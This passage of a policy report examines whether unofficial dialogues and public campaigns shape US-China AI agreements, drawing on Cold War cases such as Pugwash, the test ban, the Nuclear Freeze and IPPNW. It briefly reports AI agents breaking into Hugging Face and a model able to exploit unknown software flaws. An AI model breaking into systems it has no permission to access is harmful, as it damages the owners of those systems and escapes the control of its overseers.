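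An emergency line had also come up at the 2023 summit. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reported that Xi and Wang Yi seemed serious about creating one. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but the team showed little interest. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments had quietly discussed an emergency channel.

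Tsinghua scholars made similar proposals in public. Around the time of the May summit, one called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", according to *China US launch AI dialogue*. On 3 September, three weeks before the White House announced the channel, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) proposed confidence-building measures for cyber incidents involving AI. American officials had been talking about a channel since May, so her article was not the source of the agreement.

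Some outside experts expected less than the governments announced. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism was too ambitious for the next stage of talks. Paul Triolo had suggested one that included agreed red lines. AI agents then broke into Hugging Face, and in September the governments announced a channel, though they have announced nothing as detailed as Triolo's proposal.

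Mythos and the break-in explain the timing better than any dialogue or campaign does. Unofficial work may have influenced the choice of a communication channel. But governments have used crisis lines for decades, and a White House official said in May that the administration wanted one like those it already had with China on other subjects. The case for crediting the public campaigns is no stronger. "Pacing the Frontier" came out two months before the September summit, but its signatories asked for ways to control the pace of AI development, which a phone line doesn't provide.

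Other claims of influence are no better supported. The ITU, a UN agency, says that Track 2 statements have "informed" official negotiations, but its footnote cites Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared Chinese and American documents and didn't trace any negotiation. *Navigating Sino-U.S. relations beyond diplomacy*, in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, says the digital economy dialogue has produced "practical results", but the results it describes are agreements among the participants. It reports that these agreements go to government agencies on both sides, which shows how ideas could reach officials but not whether officials used them.

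### What a proper test would need

The idea of human control of nuclear weapons is hard to trace to a single source because many people could have thought of it independently. An unusual definition or threshold would be much easier to trace. If one appeared first in a Track 2 paper and later in an official text, and dated records showed that the drafters had read the paper, there would be a strong case that the paper influenced the text.

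A dialogue may put forward dozens of ideas over seven years, and one or two will probably resemble something governments do later. To judge how much that resemblance means, researchers would also need to know which proposals went nowhere. Interviews should include officials who ignored the proposals as well as those who remember them fondly.

The governments haven't published the incident channel's rules, so there is an unusual opportunity to test whether quiet talks or public pressure influence what the rules say. Organisers of the talks could deposit their detailed proposals with a library now, and campaigners could deposit their demands. Both would be opened and compared with the rules once those are public. This still wouldn't show what Chinese officials had read, and the Chinese government is unlikely to open its files.

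### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They discussed how to reduce the danger of nuclear war and asked governments to do so. The conferences' most closely studied contribution was to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

The argument for limiting missile defences is that they can make both countries less safe, even though they seem to protect the country that has them. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival may build enough missiles to overwhelm the defence, or may fear that the country could attack first and then stop the weakened retaliation. Both countries could end up with more weapons and a stronger reason to fire early in a crisis.

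In early 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, made this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, so the idea came partly from inside the American defence establishment. The Soviet scientists weren't persuaded at first, but they kept discussing it with Americans at Pugwash and in a smaller study group that Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, helped lead.

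Three years later the Soviet government still rejected the argument. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Premier Alexei Kosygin, who replied that defensive weapons were moral because they saved lives. The following month the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of accepting a limit. By the summer of 1968 Moscow was willing to negotiate on defensive as well as offensive weapons. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

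In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista used Soviet documents and interviews to argue that contacts between scientists helped change Soviet policy. His case is much stronger than any yet made about AI, because the Soviet scientists heard an unfamiliar argument, resisted it, and later had colleagues who made it within the Soviet system. But the policy may also have changed because the missile defenses around Moscow worked poorly and the Soviets had reason to fear that the Americans would build better ones.

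Public pressure also mattered in Washington. Many Americans objected when the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle. In August 1969 an amendment to stop the programme failed in the Senate by one vote, which the vice-president cast. The protesters and the scientists both made it easier to agree on limits, though they weren't running a joint campaign.

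### The Dartmouth Conference and the test ban

In 1960, with President Eisenhower's encouragement, the American magazine editor Norman Cousins started a series of meetings between prominent Americans and Soviets. The first took place at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The series was broader than Pugwash, with writers, economists and former officials discussing the whole US-Soviet relationship. The third meeting opened in Massachusetts during the Cuban missile crisis, and the participants decided to continue.

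Dartmouth is harder than Pugwash to connect to a particular treaty. Its clearest link is Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev after the crisis. Both leaders wanted to limit nuclear tests but disagreed about how many inspections to allow. In the spring of 1963 Cousins advised Kennedy to make a new public offer of peace. Kennedy did so in June, and by August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

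Cousins also campaigned in public. He had helped found SANE, an American group opposed to nuclear testing, in 1957, and in 1963 he helped organise a campaign for the treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19. The leaders reached an agreement with the help of quiet diplomacy, and public campaigning then helped Kennedy get it through the Senate.

Cousins, who is at the centre of this story, told much of it himself in *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972). Many other things encouraged the leaders to act, including the fright of the missile crisis. Kissinger and Allison attribute the treaty to the wish to protect people from radioactive fallout, a danger that campaigners had worked for years to publicise.

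### The Nuclear Freeze

The American Nuclear Freeze campaign was much larger than Pugwash or Dartmouth. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement each could verify. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the proposal in 1980. It fitted on a page and most voters could understand it.

About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn, voters approved nuclear freeze proposals in nearly every state with one on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after members weakened it, but the Senate did not pass one. The freeze never took place, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 of the 50 states in 1984.

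Reagan did change how he spoke about nuclear weapons. In April 1982, as the campaign grew, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and told protesters that he was with them. His government began talks on long-range weapons that June. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty eliminating a class of shorter-range nuclear missiles.

Historians disagree about how much of this came from public pressure. Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) gives protesters in the United States and Europe a large share of the credit. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) finds that activism helped push American presidents into negotiating. Others say Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviets to compromise, or that Gorbachev made the decisive difference.

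The campaign probably had its greatest effect on Reagan's tone and his decision to begin talks, because those changes came while it was growing. It explains less about the 1987 treaty, since by then the campaign had declined and Gorbachev had been in power for more than two years.

Public pressure also had drawbacks. Reagan suggested in 1982 that foreign agents were helping to instigate the freeze movement, much as critics now accuse supporters of AI cooperation of helping China. Many arms control specialists disliked the freeze because it would have stopped useful changes to weapons along with dangerous ones. Some historians think the campaign also encouraged Reagan to propose a new missile defence system in 1983, partly to offer frightened voters a different answer. If so, the campaign helped endanger the treaty that the Pugwash scientists had supported.

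### The doctors

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) campaigned publicly and also had access to leaders. Two heart specialists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov of Moscow, led its founding in 1980. They told the public that doctors could do almost nothing for the victims of a nuclear war, and asked governments to prevent one. By 1985, when the group won the Nobel Peace Prize, it had more than 100,000 members in about 40 countries.

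IPPNW met this report's four tests for a visible coalition. It had national organisations in both rival powers, made shared public demands, lasted, and became famous. In 1982, Soviet television broadcast a discussion in which American and Soviet doctors described the effects of nuclear war.

Chazov was hardly independent. He treated the Soviet leaders, including Leonid Brezhnev, and sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee. After the Nobel announcement, critics pointed out that he had signed a 1973 letter attacking Sakharov. But the group could broadcast in the Soviet Union and meet its leaders because of his position.

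Soviet citizens without such protection were treated very differently, because the state accepted only peace movements whose leaders it had chosen. In June 1982 a small group in Moscow called for more trust and contact between the two countries. The police harassed its members, and the authorities put one of the founders, Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital.

IPPNW's influence is hard to isolate. It campaigned for an end to nuclear testing, and the Soviet Union paused its tests from August 1985 until early 1987. Lown met Gorbachev in December 1985 and urged him to continue the pause, and Gorbachev extended it the next month. But Gorbachev also hoped to embarrass the United States, which kept testing despite the doctors' campaign.

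### When Track 2 does not reach governments

Scholars use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas from unofficial talks into policy. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye studied security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia and found that they often changed how participants thought but rarely changed policy directly. To have wider influence, participants had to persuade people at home who hadn't attended, and a hostile political climate could prevent this.

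Participants can also be too close to their governments. Scholars need official connections to get officials to listen, but those connections make them less willing to say what officials don't want to hear. Herman Kraft (2000) called this the "autonomy dilemma" in an article on Track 2 in Southeast Asia. Tsinghua's experts, who have close ties to the state, face the same dilemma.

The political system also matters. Thomas Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas Do Not Float Freely*, compared how Western and Soviet experts promoted new thinking on security in the 1980s. Experts could easily get a hearing in Washington, but their ideas then needed a large coalition to become policy. In Moscow, experts found it very hard to reach the top leader, but policy could change quickly once he was convinced. This would explain why protest was useful in the United States while private access mattered more in the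 Soviet Union.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

China today is closer to the Soviet Union in this respect. A campaign in the United States can lobby Congress and threaten politicians with losing votes. In China, organisations must register with the state and protesters need police permission. Since 2017, foreign non-profits have also had to find an approved Chinese sponsor and register with the police, and they may not take part in political activities.

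Chinese leaders pay attention to public opinion, but they limit who can organise it. In 2015 a former television journalist, Chai Jing, released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about air pollution. More than 100 million people watched it within days. The new environment minister, Chen Jining, praised it, but the authorities removed it from Chinese websites about a week after its release. The episode suggests that even a sympathetic minister can't protect a public campaign once the leadership becomes nervous. Chen is now the party secretary of Shanghai, where he met Geoffrey Hinton in 2025.

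A coalition on AI would therefore probably need a Chinese partner with official approval, just as IPPNW needed a Soviet one, Yevgeny Chazov. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Zheng Nanning, who has briefed China's top leaders on AI, would resemble Chazov more than an independent Chinese activist would. American critics would say that such a partner was speaking for Beijing, and they would sometimes be right. The coalition could reduce the problem by making only demands that its American members would make even without a Chinese partner.

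Another difference is that private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas only governments could freeze the production of nuclear weapons. Sullivan points out that many of these companies compete with one another in the United States, so any effort to reduce the risks has to involve more people. Campaigners can pressure companies directly, especially if employees join in, as they did with "Pacing the Frontier", but companies can also fund opposing campaigns. A dialogue between scholars and retired officials may not reach anyone who decides whether to release a model.

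There is also less time to reach an agreement on AI. Eight years passed between the Udaipur paper and the missile defence treaty, and two AI models built eight years apart would have very little in common. Kissinger and Allison think AI is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. They suggested that the two presidents create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track 2. Experts' arguments might then lead to decisions sooner, but the group would depend on the two leaders' interest.

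An AI agreement would also be harder to verify, because the satellites used to monitor the 1972 treaty can't show what an AI model does. Private groups may be able to help. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The project showed that the Soviet Union would accept American monitors on its territory, after the two governments had argued about inspections for decades. Independent laboratories in the United States and China could try something similar with AI models.
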